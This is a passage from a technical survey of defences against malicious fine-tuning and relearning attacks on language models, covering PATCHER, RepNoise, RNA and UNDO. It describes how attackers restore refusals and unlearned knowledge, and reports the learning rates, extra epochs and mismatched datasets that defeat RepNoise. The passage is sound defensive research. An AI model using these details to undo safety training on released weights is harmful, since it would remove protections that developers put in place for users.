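Later methods try to make the simulated attacks longer, more varied or more useful to the defender. TAR needs a new attack for every outer step, which makes long simulations very expensive. PATCHER, the method that *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduces, runs one long attack and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then reuses that change for many defensive steps, with the loss

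$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{CE}}(\theta + \delta, \mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{CE}}(\theta, \mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}})$$

The first term trains the model to give safe answers even after someone adds $\delta$ to its weights, the second keeps the unmodified model safe, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. As training changes the original weights, $\delta$ gradually becomes out of date, because a fresh attack would now take a different path. In the paper's analysis, reusing $\delta$ for $k$ steps adds an error proportional to $\eta^2 k$. When the learning rate is small, this error matters less than the error from simulating too short an attack, so the method reuses a somewhat outdated $\delta$ in order to simulate longer attacks.

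The paper tested PATCHER on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests after full fine-tuning. After an attack with the BeaverTails dataset, the PATCHER model complied with 18.2% of AdvBench requests, compared with 56.0% for a baseline that had only supervised fine-tuning. With the Toxic-DPO dataset, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%. Longer simulated attacks evidently protect better against some fine-tuning data than others. TAR did worse than the baseline in every comparison, although results for a rival method on a new and smaller model should be treated with caution. These experiments measured refusal, so they don't show whether PATCHER could keep unlearned knowledge from returning.

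According to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, AntiDote alternates between training a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce harmful LoRA weights for the model and training the model to withstand them. The attacks can therefore adapt as the defence improves, whereas TAR's come from a fixed list. AntiDote also trains directly against LoRA fine-tuning, which broke TAR's biology model. But it covers only the attacks its hypernetwork can produce, and those may differ from what someone later gets by ordinary fine-tuning on harmful text. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) include MLAC, TAR and AntiDote in a survey of fifteen defences that each rely on a limited model of the attacker, but they test none of these three.

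*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) describes hundreds of small experiments with ways of making unlearning last, from direct edits to the weights to blocking updates during relearning. Almost all of them raised the loss on the forget set, but relearning usually brought it straight back down. Simulated attacks were among the few components that consistently helped. MUDMAN, the paper's method, combines them with other changes to the unlearning updates, and the paper reports that it outperforms TAR. The paper allowed MMLU to fall by at most one percentage point during unlearning, far less than TAR's average loss of 10.6 points.

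The paper also proposes a reason why simulated attacks help. Ordinary unlearning may deactivate the mechanism behind a harmful capability without removing it from the network. Gradients measure how much each weight affects the output, so they can't locate a mechanism that currently has no effect, and further unlearning doesn't change it. Fine-tuning a copy of the model reactivates the mechanism. The defender can then calculate gradients on the copy to find the weights responsible and change them in the original.

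If this hypothesis is right, training against simulated attacks could remove knowledge that ordinary unlearning only hides. TAR's results suggest that this removal can be far from complete. TAR also takes its gradients from a fine-tuned copy, but after 750 rounds of simulated attacks on biology, LoRA fine-tuning still brought the model's score back to 68%.

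## Pushing the model's representations of harmful text toward noise

TAR simulates a new attack at every outer step, which is slow and leaves the model exposed to attacks unlike the simulated ones. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) simulates no attacks. Its method, RepNoise, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text look like random noise. It draws on earlier findings that safety training mostly bypasses harmful capabilities instead of removing them, so an attacker only has to undo the bypass. If the activations on harmful text carried no information about that text, fine-tuning would have little to build on.

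Rosati and colleagues built RepNoise so that chat models that already refused harmful requests would keep refusing them after an attack. Other researchers later used RepNoise for unlearning, but the original experiments measure whether a model complies with a request, not whether it contains the information needed to answer.

### Four conditions for immunization

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, sets out four conditions that a defence of this kind should meet: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability. It calls a model that meets all four immunized.

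Resistance has a strong and a weak form. Suppose the defender measures harmfulness with a score $f$ and accepts values up to $\phi$, and let $\theta_t$ be the weights after $t$ steps of harmful fine-tuning. Strong resistance means that $f(\theta_t) \le \phi$ for every $t$. Weak resistance means that this holds for every $t$ up to the most steps the attacker can run. RepNoise aims for the weak form. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) similarly says that a newer method, BECON, slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

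Stability means the defended model does about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Generalization means the defence works against harmful data that the defender never had, either from the same domain or, more ambitiously, from a different one. Trainability means people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes about as quickly as before. The researchers treat trainability as optional, since a model that nobody could fine-tune would still be safe from attack. But without trainability, people with harmless aims would have a reason to undo the defence.

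They also recommend a strict value for $\phi$, equal to the harmfulness of the original model before any attack. In their view, ending up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack may be a useful interim goal, but it isn't enough for a model to count as defended.

### The three-part loss

RepNoise needs paired data. Each harmful question comes with a harmful answer and a safe one, usually a refusal. The loss is

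$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \lambda_{n}\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \lambda_{a}\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary next-word loss on the safe answers, and the ascent term is the same loss on the harmful answers, so together they are essentially GradDiff. To keep the ascent term from swamping the others, Rosati and colleagues use its logarithm in practice. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from a standard Gaussian distribution, and $\lambda_n$ and $\lambda_a$ set the balance. (The paper calls these weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but its main text and its algorithm assign them to opposite terms.)

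In theory, the noise term is a KL divergence between the distribution of the activations and the Gaussian. Calculating it requires the probability density of the activations, but the defender only has samples of them. Rosati and colleagues therefore use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions through samples alone. In its basic form, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(n,n')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,n)]$$

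where $z$ and $z'$ are activations, $n$ and $n'$ are draws of random noise, and the kernel $k$ is close to 1 for points near each other and close to 0 for points far apart. If the activations are distributed like the noise, the three averages cancel out. MMD is also differentiable, so training can reduce it by gradient descent.

RepNoise applies both the noise term and the ascent term at every layer. The noise term uses each layer's output before the network adds it to the output of earlier layers, because neighbouring layers' activations are very similar after the addition. For the ascent term, RepNoise feeds each layer's activations directly into the model's output head and measures how well they predict the harmful answer. If the ascent term were applied only at the final layer, training could satisfy it by changing just the last few layers, which would leave the earlier activations intact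 for an attacker to reuse.

A mask excludes the tokens that the harmful and safe versions share, mostly those of the question, because the model still has to understand a harmful question to refuse it.

### The information-theoretic argument

Rosati and colleagues justify this loss with mutual information. Whereas Deeb and Roger apply it to the weights, RepNoise aims to reduce $I(X;Z)$, the amount that the activations $Z$ reveal about the harmful text $X$. If $Y$ is the model's output, the data processing inequality gives

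$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

because the output can't contain information about the text that the activations have already lost.

To connect this with fine-tuning, the researchers borrow a formula for the probability that training will take a model from its starting weights $\theta_0$ to weights $\theta_*$ that do well on a new task. Their simplified version is

$$p(\theta_* \mid \theta_0) \approx e^{-[\mathcal{L}(\theta_*) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_0)]} \int_{\theta_0}^{\theta_*} e^{-\int_{0}^{t_*} \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\,dt}\, d\theta(t)$$

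where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on harmful text. The first factor depends on the difference in loss between the start and the end. The second adds up the possible training paths and gives less weight to those with large gradients. Their theorem states that the starting weights with the smallest $I(X;Z)$ also make this probability smallest. The proof goes from less information in the activations to a higher loss on harmful text, and from there to larger gradients and less likely paths.

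Several of these steps are approximate. The original formula, from work by Achille, Mbeng and Soatto on moving between tasks, includes the randomness of training and a divergence term, which measures whether nearby paths spread apart or draw together. Rosati and colleagues drop the randomness and set the divergence to zero. They acknowledge that the divergence could matter a great deal, because paths that draw together might make the harmful weights much easier to reach. Their proof also assumes that reducing $I(Z;Y)$ raises the loss, but the theorem it relies on only covers the opposite direction. Finally, the first factor, as printed, grows when the starting loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)$ rises, which is the opposite of what the argument needs, so the theorem has to depend on the second factor.

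A low MMD also doesn't guarantee that the activations carry no information about the text. That would require them to follow the same noise distribution whatever the text was, but MMD only compares a batch of activations with a batch of noise. It could be close to zero even if each text still had its own recognisable activations, as long as the batch as a whole looked Gaussian.

The argument also applies only to activations at release, and the attacker then changes the weights that produce them. The harmful text still enters the network, so fine-tuning could retrain the early layers to pass on information about it. So the theory is better read as a motivation for the loss than as a guarantee. It doesn't give a minimum number of steps or samples an attacker would need, which is the kind of result *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends.

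### Results on Llama-2-7B-chat

The main experiments use BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers covering 14 categories of harm, including animal abuse, violent crime and terrorism. Rosati and colleagues trained the defence on 10,000 pairs, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers at three learning rates. They asked the fine-tuned model 300 new harmful questions, and a classifier scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The table gives average scores at the lowest and highest learning rates.

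| Defence | Before attack | Lowest rate, 1,000 samples | Lowest rate, 10,000 samples | Highest rate, 1,000 samples | Highest rate, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Ascent only | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Stability and ascent | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
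| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

At the lowest rate, 10,000 harmful samples raised the undefended model's score to 0.74 but the RepNoise model's only to 0.12. Extra refusal training gave no protection. Security Vectors did slightly better than RepNoise against the weakest attacks, but it requires the defender to control the fine-tuning run, so it can't protect weights that someone has already downloaded. RepNoise narrowly fails the strict threshold of 0.05, since even its lowest score after an attack is above that.

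These are best-case results, because the defence and the attack used the same samples. But when the researchers split the data and attacked with 5,000 samples that weren't used in the defence, the scores were almost as low, between 0.08 and 0.12. The defence also worked on BeaverTails categories that the researchers left out of defensive training, which were crime, privacy, toxicity, violence and sexual content. When they attacked with samples from each, the model defended with RepNoise never scored above 0.14, while the undefended model scored between 0.40 and 0.81.

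One control complicates the explanation that RepNoise works by removing information. After training on 10,000 samples, a model that started from random weights scored between 0.82 and 0.86, so the classifier evidently gives high scores to text that resembles harmful answers, whether or not the text would help anyone. The RepNoise model learned to imitate harmful text more slowly than this model did, which removing information shouldn't cause by itself. RepNoise may instead have moved the weights to a place that gradient descent has trouble leaving, which is how Henderson and colleagues explained MLAC.

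RepNoise does little damage to general ability. The model's MMLU score fell from 46% to 45%, and the largest loss across five standard benchmarks was two points, on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. TAR lowered MMLU scores far more, although it was removing knowledge, a harder task than preserving refusals. RepNoise also made the model more cautious. It fully answered 71% of harmless questions that only sounded dangerous, down from 88% before RepNoise.

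The defended model could still learn harmless tasks. After training on five datasets for turning text into structured data, it matched or slightly exceeded the original model on every one. But this training sometimes weakened the defence. A weak attack brought the score to 0.27 after the model had trained on one of the datasets, news reports in Dutch and English, compared with 0.08 before any harmless training.

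Rosati and colleagues' results don't support their claim that RepNoise also defends against ordinary instruction training, which can accidentally erode refusals. On a five-point harmfulness scale, training on the Alpaca instruction dataset raised the original model's score from 1.02 to 1.68 and a RepNoise model's score from 1.16 to 2.13.

RepNoise appeared to work even better on other chat models, but as with TAR, some of the low scores came from broken models. On Llama-2-13B and four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the scores after attacks never exceeded 0.12 and were often zero. The researchers found that very low scores often came from models that had stopped producing fluent text. In one example, a Qwen model answered a question about stealing corn by repeating the word "corn".

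### Which parts of the method matter

Without either the noise term or the ascent term, the defence failed against the strongest attack in the table. Removing the noise term raised the score from 0.12 to 0.71. Removing the ascent term raised it to 0.74, and even the weakest attack then reached 0.77, well above the undefended model's 0.47. Pushing activations toward noise therefore made this model easier to attack unless training also raised the loss on harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noise alone may remove irrelevant detail and leave simpler representations that are easier to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the premise that noisy activations give fine-tuning little to build on.

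The method also needs its other components. With the ascent term applied only at the output, scores after the six attacks ranged from 0.38 to 0.69. Without the mask, the model resisted some attacks but failed badly against others.

Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's protection to the fact that it changes layers throughout the model. They froze groups of layers during defensive training, so that RepNoise couldn't change them, then attacked the resulting models.

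| Layers frozen during the defence | Lowest rate, 1,000 samples | Lowest rate, 10,000 samples | Middle rate, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Freezing layers 0–10 removed the protection completely, while freezing layers 20–31 had little effect on it. Two other measurements are consistent with this. Training with only the stability and ascent terms changed the weights most in the last layers and made harmful text less probable mainly there. RepNoise spread both effects more evenly through the network.

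The freezing experiment shows that RepNoise has to change the early layers to work, but not that information has disappeared from them. RMU also changes activations at an early layer, and a handful of examples can undo it, so early changes aren't enough on their own. It is also hard to explain why freezing only the last layer let one attack through, with a score of 0.67, when freezing layers 20–31, which appear to include the last one, did not. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so chance may account for some of these differences.

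### What the probes found

To test more directly whether RepNoise removes information about harm, Rosati and colleagues trained linear probes to classify questions and answers from BeaverTails as harmful or harmless. These probes are simple classifiers that take a layer's activations as input. If RepNoise had removed the information, they should do worse on the defended model.

In the paper's main text, probes on a RepNoise model were significantly less accurate than probes on the original model or on one trained with only the stability and ascent terms. Attacking the RepNoise model didn't raise the probes' accuracy. But the probed model used an early version of RepNoise, with $\beta = 4$. In the tuning experiments, that setting gave a score of 0.65 under the strongest attack in the main table, so it barely protected the model.

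The version that did resist attacks used $\beta = 0.001$. In the same test, its average probe accuracy was only 0.003 lower than the original model's, a difference that wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.065$). The resistant model had therefore lost almost no information that a linear probe could find, and the setting with a clear loss of information gave little resistance. Removing information seems unlikely to explain the protection in the main results.

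A linear probe can miss information that a more complex classifier would find, so even a large drop in accuracy wouldn't prove that the information was removed. The probes also test whether the model can recognise harm, which it needs to do to refuse, rather than whether it retains the details of a dangerous procedure. A model could lose either one and keep the other. Attacks on the original model didn't increase the information about harm that the probes detected, which fits the view that harmful fine-tuning mostly uses information the model already has.

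### Where RepNoise fails

Rosati and colleagues report ways to defeat their method. With 10,000 samples and a learning rate above those in the main experiments, the score reached 0.74, as high as for an undefended model, while the text stayed fluent. A second pass through the same data at the highest of the original rates also defeated the method.

The defence is just as sensitive to the defender's choices. The next table shows how it performed against the strongest attack in the main results when the researchers changed one defensive training setting at a time.

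| Change to the defence | Score after attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.74 |
| Two passes through the data instead of one | 0.78 |
| $\beta$ ten times larger | 0.38 |
| $\beta$ ten times smaller | 0.75 |

Changing the random seed could be enough to lose the protection. The main results all use seed 42, which gave the headline figure of 0.12. With seeds 7 and 17, the same attack reached 0.75 and 0.77. (The paper's text reports that the defence held up especially well with seed 17, which contradicts its own table.) The researchers say they left averages over seeds out of the main results because the method was so sensitive. They deny having picked the best seed, and 42 is a common default, but the defence failed with two of the three seeds, so 0.12 looks more like a good outcome than a typical one. The amount of data also mattered, as a defence trained on 1,000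 pairs failed against most attacks, while one trained on 5,000 generally withstood them.

The defence also fails when the attacker uses a different dataset from the defender. HEX-PHI is a set of harmful questions similar to BeaverTails, but with different sources, different formatting and some new categories, such as malware. When the researchers defended a model with BeaverTails and attacked it with only 100 HEX-PHI samples, the score reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 when they attacked it with 100 BeaverTails samples. Adding 230 other HEX-PHI questions to the defence lowered the score for the HEX-PHI attack to 0.01, so RepNoise can defend against the new data if the defender has examples of them.

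A larger change of subject gave similar results. A model defended with BeaverTails scored between 0.63 and 0.68 after an attack that trained it to continue toxic text. Under the weakest version of that attack, it did worse than an undefended model, which scored 0.40. RepNoise therefore generalizes within a dataset but not reliably beyond it. This is a serious limitation because a defender can't know what data an attacker will use. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four other immunization methods, mainly on image models, and found that their protection also weakened substantially when the attacker's data, learning rate or starting weights differed from those the defender had assumed.

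### RepNoise as an unlearning method

Rosati and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to unlearning. They applied RepNoise to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no refusal training to protect. This initially cut the model's harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08. But fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful samples at the lowest learning rate raised it to 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the undefended model. RepNoise's protection against fine-tuning seems to depend on the model having already learned to refuse.

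*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) adapted the original RepNoise code for unlearning, replacing the harmful and safe answers with the WMDP forget and retain sets. On Zephyr-7B, RepNoise lowered the biology score to 29.7% and left MMLU at 53.3%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the biology score was still 59.9% before any relearning attack. The Zephyr result is comparable to RMU's, with a somewhat larger loss on MMLU, but the Llama result suggests that RepNoise is also sensitive to its settings when used for unlearning.

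Using RepNoise for unlearning also changes what the noise has to do. Most of the knowledge needed to explain how to pick pockets appears throughout ordinary text, and RepNoise only has to keep the model from giving the explanation. For WMDP, it has to keep the model from recovering specific correct answers. Che and colleagues attacked RepNoise along with other unlearning methods, and Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as from the original.

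### Random noise augmentation

Random noise augmentation (RNA) has a similar name but a different purpose, which is to protect the knowledge that an unlearned model is supposed to keep. Dang, Hoang and colleagues introduced it in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025). They noticed that one word from the forget set can disrupt the model's answer to an otherwise harmless question. In their main test, they replaced a wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the WMDP forget set. The right answer was still among the options, but accuracy for Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU fell from 56.8% to 47.3%.

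Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Single words from the forget set can set off RMU's random activations even in unrelated text. They call resistance to such words retain-robustness and distinguish it from forget-robustness, which is resistance to attempts to recover the unlearned knowledge. They have in mind ordinary users who send questions through an interface and have no access to the weights.

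RepNoise pushes activations on harmful text toward noise, whereas RNA adds a little noise to the targets for retain text. In RMU, the retain term becomes

$$\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - (M_{\text{frozen}}(t) + \delta)\rVert_2^2, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I)$$

where $\nu$ is the variance of the noise. The model learns to tolerate small disturbances in its activations on ordinary text, including those that a stray forget-set word causes. Dang and colleagues estimate the probability that an RNA model will reject such a disturbance as

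$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert g^{\text{per}}\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance, and $g^{\text{per}}$ and $g$ are the gradients of the loss with and without the forget-set word. More training noise raises the probability, but never above one half, so the guarantee is fairly weak. In practice, too much noise also lowers accuracy.

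With RNA, the RMU model's accuracy on the altered questions rose from 47.3% to 52.3%. A variant called Adaptive RMU improved more, from 43.3% to 56.6%, close to the original model's 59.8%. Scores on WMDP and ordinary MMLU hardly changed.

RNA doesn't make the unlearning last longer. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on between 5 and 1,000 forget-set samples, those with RNA appeared to recover the unlearned knowledge faster than those without it. They suggest that the noise smooths the loss landscape, which gives the attacker's training a clearer gradient.

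## Distilling an unlearned model into random or damaged weights

TAR and RepNoise both start from a trained model and train it further. Lee and colleagues tested how well further training could work under ideal conditions. They took a model that already knew the unwanted material and trained it to match the outputs of a data-filtered model, one trained from scratch without that material. No real unlearning method has such a good target to copy. The resulting model still relearned the material much faster than the data-filtered model did, so matching the right outputs was not enough to make unlearning last.

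### Copying a data-filtered model

The researchers trained small models from scratch so that they would know exactly what was in each one's training data. In the language task, the goal was to remove a model's ability in Korean while keeping its ability in English. The original model had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion tokens of Korean. The data-filtered model had the same architecture but was trained only on the English text.

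The goal of the arithmetic task was to remove a 300-million-parameter model's ability to multiply and divide while keeping its ability to add and subtract. The model was trained on ordinary English text mixed with equations and short word problems. In the data-filtered version's training data, more English text replaced the multiplication and division examples.

The researchers copied the data-filtered models by distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. The loss is a KL divergence:

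$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x;\theta)}\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the teacher's probability that the next token is $i$, and $q_i$ is the student's. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's predictions, even when they are wrong. Half the distillation text in the language task was Korean, but the teacher had never learned Korean, so the student learned to predict it just as badly.

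Each teacher had two students, one initialized with the weights of the original model, which could do the forget task, and the other with random weights. Both students' loss was close to zero by the end of distillation.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the teacher and both students on the forget task for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates. In the language task, each attack used about eight million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean the original model was trained on.

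The student that started with the original weights relearned the forget task quickly, both in its worst case and at every learning rate. The student that started with random weights relearned about as slowly as the data-filtered model. Both students had learned from the same teacher and the same text and gave nearly the same outputs before the attack, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

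### Why matching outputs isn't enough

Many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs, and distillation only looks for one of them. Let $z_i$ be the student's logit for token $i$, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i$$

which reaches zero when the student agrees with the teacher. From then on, training has no reason to change the weights, whatever they still contain. A student that knows Korean can reach this point by blocking the effect of its knowledge on its outputs. Fine-tuning on Korean text then only has to remove the block.

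The student with random weights has no knowledge of Korean to block. It could only learn the language from the teacher's predictions, which contain very little Korean. In their post about the paper, Lee and colleagues compare this to an algebra teacher who pretends not to know algebra, so the pupils won't learn it.

The experiment shows that even a perfect version of a method that trains only a model's outputs, such as GradDiff or MaxEnt, could leave the model easy to retrain. The result applies less directly to TAR, whose loss depends on what happens after fine-tuning, or to RepNoise, whose loss also depends on activations. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Lee and colleagues conclude more broadly that training can change a model's behaviour drastically while leaving its underlying capabilities intact.

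### Unlearn-and-Distill

A developer who had a data-filtered model wouldn't need to copy it, so the method is only useful if an ordinary unlearned model can serve as the teacher instead. In Unlearn-and-Distill, the developer first applies an existing unlearning method to the trained model, then distils the result into a randomly initialised model of the same architecture.

Lee and colleagues tried this with GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU. MaxEnt came close to an ideal teacher in the language task. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about what uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The researchers distilled on the original training data, including the Korean, without labelling any of it.

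For all three methods and both tasks, the distilled student was harder to retrain than its teacher. In some cases it relearned almost as slowly as the data-filtered model. This held both on average across learning rates and in the worst case.

The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic. The RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. It had also lost more of its ability to add and subtract, getting 62% of those problems right compared with 80%. Its student relearned faster than the other students, but more slowly than the teacher. Lee and colleagues suggest that if unlearning suppresses a capability too weakly, the capability can pass to the student through the teacher's outputs.

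That explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on this one case. RMU was also a poor teacher in the language task, where even its mildest setting raised the loss on English to 5.46, more than MaxEnt did, while raising the loss on Korean only to 7.27. Lee and colleagues don't report a similar weakness in that task, so the quality of the teacher may not fully explain the weakness here.

The models in these experiments were also very weak. The original model's English loss of 4.94 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.7%. The experiments therefore show that a model can be distilled without passing on a rudimentary grasp of Korean, which may be easier to exclude than a large model's knowledge of virology.

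### UNDO

Unlearn-and-Distill throws away everything in the original weights, including all the knowledge that the developer wants to keep, and then pays to teach it again. Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO) keeps part of the original weights to reduce this cost. It has three steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, which gives the suppressed model.
2. Make a copy of the suppressed model and damage its weights.
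3. Distil the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy works again.

The second step changes every weight in the network according to

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise. Lee and colleagues draw it with Xavier initialization, a standard way of choosing the starting weights of a new network.

Suppose a weight in the suppressed model is 0.5, with $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a noise draw of 0.02. The new weight is

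$$(1 - 0.6)\times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.2 + 0.0012 = 0.2012$$

The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ sets the fraction of the old weight to remove, which is 60% here. The noise scale $\beta$ sets the size of the random part. When $\alpha$ is 0, the weight is unchanged. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, none of the old weight remains and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

In this example, nearly all the change comes from shrinking the weight, and the noise adds only 0.0012. Noise matters more for small weights. With the same settings and draw, a weight of 0.02 would become 0.0092, and noise would make up 13% of the result. Still, $\beta$ had much less effect on robustness than $\alpha$ when Lee and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. It helped mainly when $\alpha$ was as low as 0.1. They found that shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

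This makes it harder to explain UNDO as the destruction of information by noise. If $\beta$ is 0, anyone could recover the suppressed model exactly by dividing every weight by $1-\alpha$, so the damage on its own removes no information. Any removal must happen in the third step, when distillation rebuilds the network. Shrinking the weights breaks the model badly enough that its outputs no longer match the teacher's, which leads distillation to change weights throughout the network. Training on the teacher's outputs then restores English but not Korean. Lee and colleagues have a similar intuition that damaging the whole network is what matters, but they don't test which of the original model's mechanisms survive distillation.

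### What robustness costs

To measure how damage affects robustness, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to the MaxEnt models with values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8. They stopped each distillation when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain task, or after one pass through the original training data. They then attacked the students and calculated

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

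where each $P$ is performance on the forget task. A score of 0 means that UNDO added nothing to ordinary unlearning, and a score of 1 means that the student resisted relearning as well as the data-filtered model. If an attack brought the unlearned model to 90% accuracy, the data-filtered model to 50% and the UNDO model to 60%, for instance, robustness would be 0.75.

More damage made the student more robust but lengthened the repair. In the language task, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ noticeably slowed relearning. In the arithmetic task, robustness improved meaningfully only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the data-filtered model's robustness with 60–80% of the compute needed to train that model.

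That figure is probably too low, because Lee and colleagues measure compute by counting training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a full training step. If the batches were the same size, 60–80% of the steps would therefore require about 80–107% of the computation, and most of the saving would disappear.

A commenter on Lee and colleagues' post calls the UNDO results underwhelming. The commenter had hoped for almost complete robustness with 1% of the compute used for pretraining, but even 50% robustness takes about 30%. The researchers reply that their attacks are unusually strong, since even the data-filtered model reaches 50% performance in the arithmetic task. They also expect large developers to have faster ways of distilling models. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper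 to run, and for them the extra compute would be small.

The critic accepts that a low-compute UNDO run could at least be a useful trial. If a lightly damaged student is no harder to retrain than its teacher, the developer might learn this before spending the compute on a full distillation.

Lee and colleagues also claim that UNDO requires less labelling than perfect filtering, which requires someone to decide whether each document in the training data is acceptable. UNDO only needs labels for the examples used in the unlearning step, around 0.01% of the training data, because the teacher's behaviour determines what the student learns from the rest.

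The same critic doubts that this is a real advantage, because a developer could train a classifier on the same small set of labelled examples and use it to filter the whole dataset. On this view, the unlearned model is itself a kind of classifier, since it produces noise when it detects harmful text and behaves normally otherwise. The researchers respond that developers can test an unlearned model's behaviour before distilling it, whereas they only learn the effects of a filter after training on the filtered data. The critic isn't convinced, because a model can fail a test of dangerous knowledge and still predict dangerous text well. Unlearning clearly requires less labelling than filtering by hand, but it is much less clear that it has this advantage over filtering with a classifier.

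### Comparison with SAM, RepNoise and UNDIAL

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with other methods, including sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and UNDIAL, on the same language and arithmetic tasks. SAM trains a model toward weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. UNDIAL, which Dong, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses distillation as UNDO does, but without damaging the weights first. It adjusts the model's own logits to suppress unwanted answers, then trains the model to match the adjusted logits.

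Each method was tested on the forget task before any attack, after 40 steps of relearning and after 500. GradDiff and MaxEnt appeared to work at first but quickly lost their effect. SAM and RepNoise also deteriorated considerably under the 500-step attack. UNDO, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.6 and MaxEnt used to unlearn the teacher, remained more robust at every attack length. For a given level of performance on the retain task, it came closest to the data-filtered model.

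The methods used different amounts of compute. MaxEnt trained for 100 steps on the language task and 10 on arithmetic. At $\alpha = 0.6$, UNDO needed around 35% of the original training data to repair the language model and 20% to repair the arithmetic model. The result shows that UNDO can make unlearning more robust than the other methods did, but not that it would still be more robust if every method used the same compute.

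Lee and colleagues tried eight settings each for SAM and RepNoise. That may be too few for RepNoise, since Rosati and colleagues had found that small changes in its settings could remove its protection. Lee and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because, in the time they spent, they couldn't find settings that kept retained ability at a reasonable level.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also found SAM unreliable. In its experiments on WMDP and on the years of historical events, SAM sometimes slightly reduced how much a model relearned, but the effect was inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability. The paper's own method, MCU, needs no distillation. It adds a term to an existing unlearning loss, and this term acts on minor components of the model's representations. Accuracy after relearning was lower with MCU than without it, and MMLU performance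 was preserved. An improvement of this kind would take far less computation than rebuilding a network, although the experiments don't establish that it makes a model as robust as a data-filtered one.

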